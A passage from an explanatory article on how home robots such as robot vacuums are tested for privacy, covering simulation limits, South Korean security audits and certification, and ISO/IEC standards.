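Testing in an occupied home also collects the kind of data the test is meant to protect. Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?* notes that some people who tried out iRobot's development vacuums felt they had not consented to how their data were used, even though the robots were labeled as recording.

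*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges* recommends simulations as a low-risk step before exposing residents to a robot, and lists several simulated homes, including Habitat and AI2-THOR. In a simulation, a computer can toss the coin, swap the machines and reset the robot thousands of times. But the test can only reveal channels that the simulator includes. If the simulated mirror doesn't reflect or the simulated walls block all sound, a score of 50% doesn't show whether a robot could learn about the room through reflections or sound in a real home.

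### Audits and standards

No published audit or standard appears to test home robots with randomised facts. In September 2025, two South Korean agencies reported on the security of six robot vacuums. They checked 40 items covering the apps, the makers' policies and the devices, according to Asia Business Daily's *Security Vulnerabilities Found in Cameras of Chinese Robot Vacuums*. Weak user authentication in products from Narwal, Dreame and Ecovacs could have let outsiders get photos from inside the home or switch on the camera. The article mentions no test of what the robots had learned.

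South Korea also certifies products for privacy. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Obtains First Government Certification for Personal Data Protection* reports that a Samsung vacuum passed 71 checks on how it protects personal information. Consumer Reports rates robot vacuums on privacy by how much the companies publish about their protections, and none earned high marks.

The main safety standard for such robots is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a final draft that will replace the 2014 edition. Its abstract covers physical contact between people and robots and the reliability of safety functions, but not privacy. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update contains no testing methods. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2024) addresses privacy in home automation, with guidelines for analysing risks and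 choosing controls. A maker that followed these guidelines could use the coin test to check whether its controls work.
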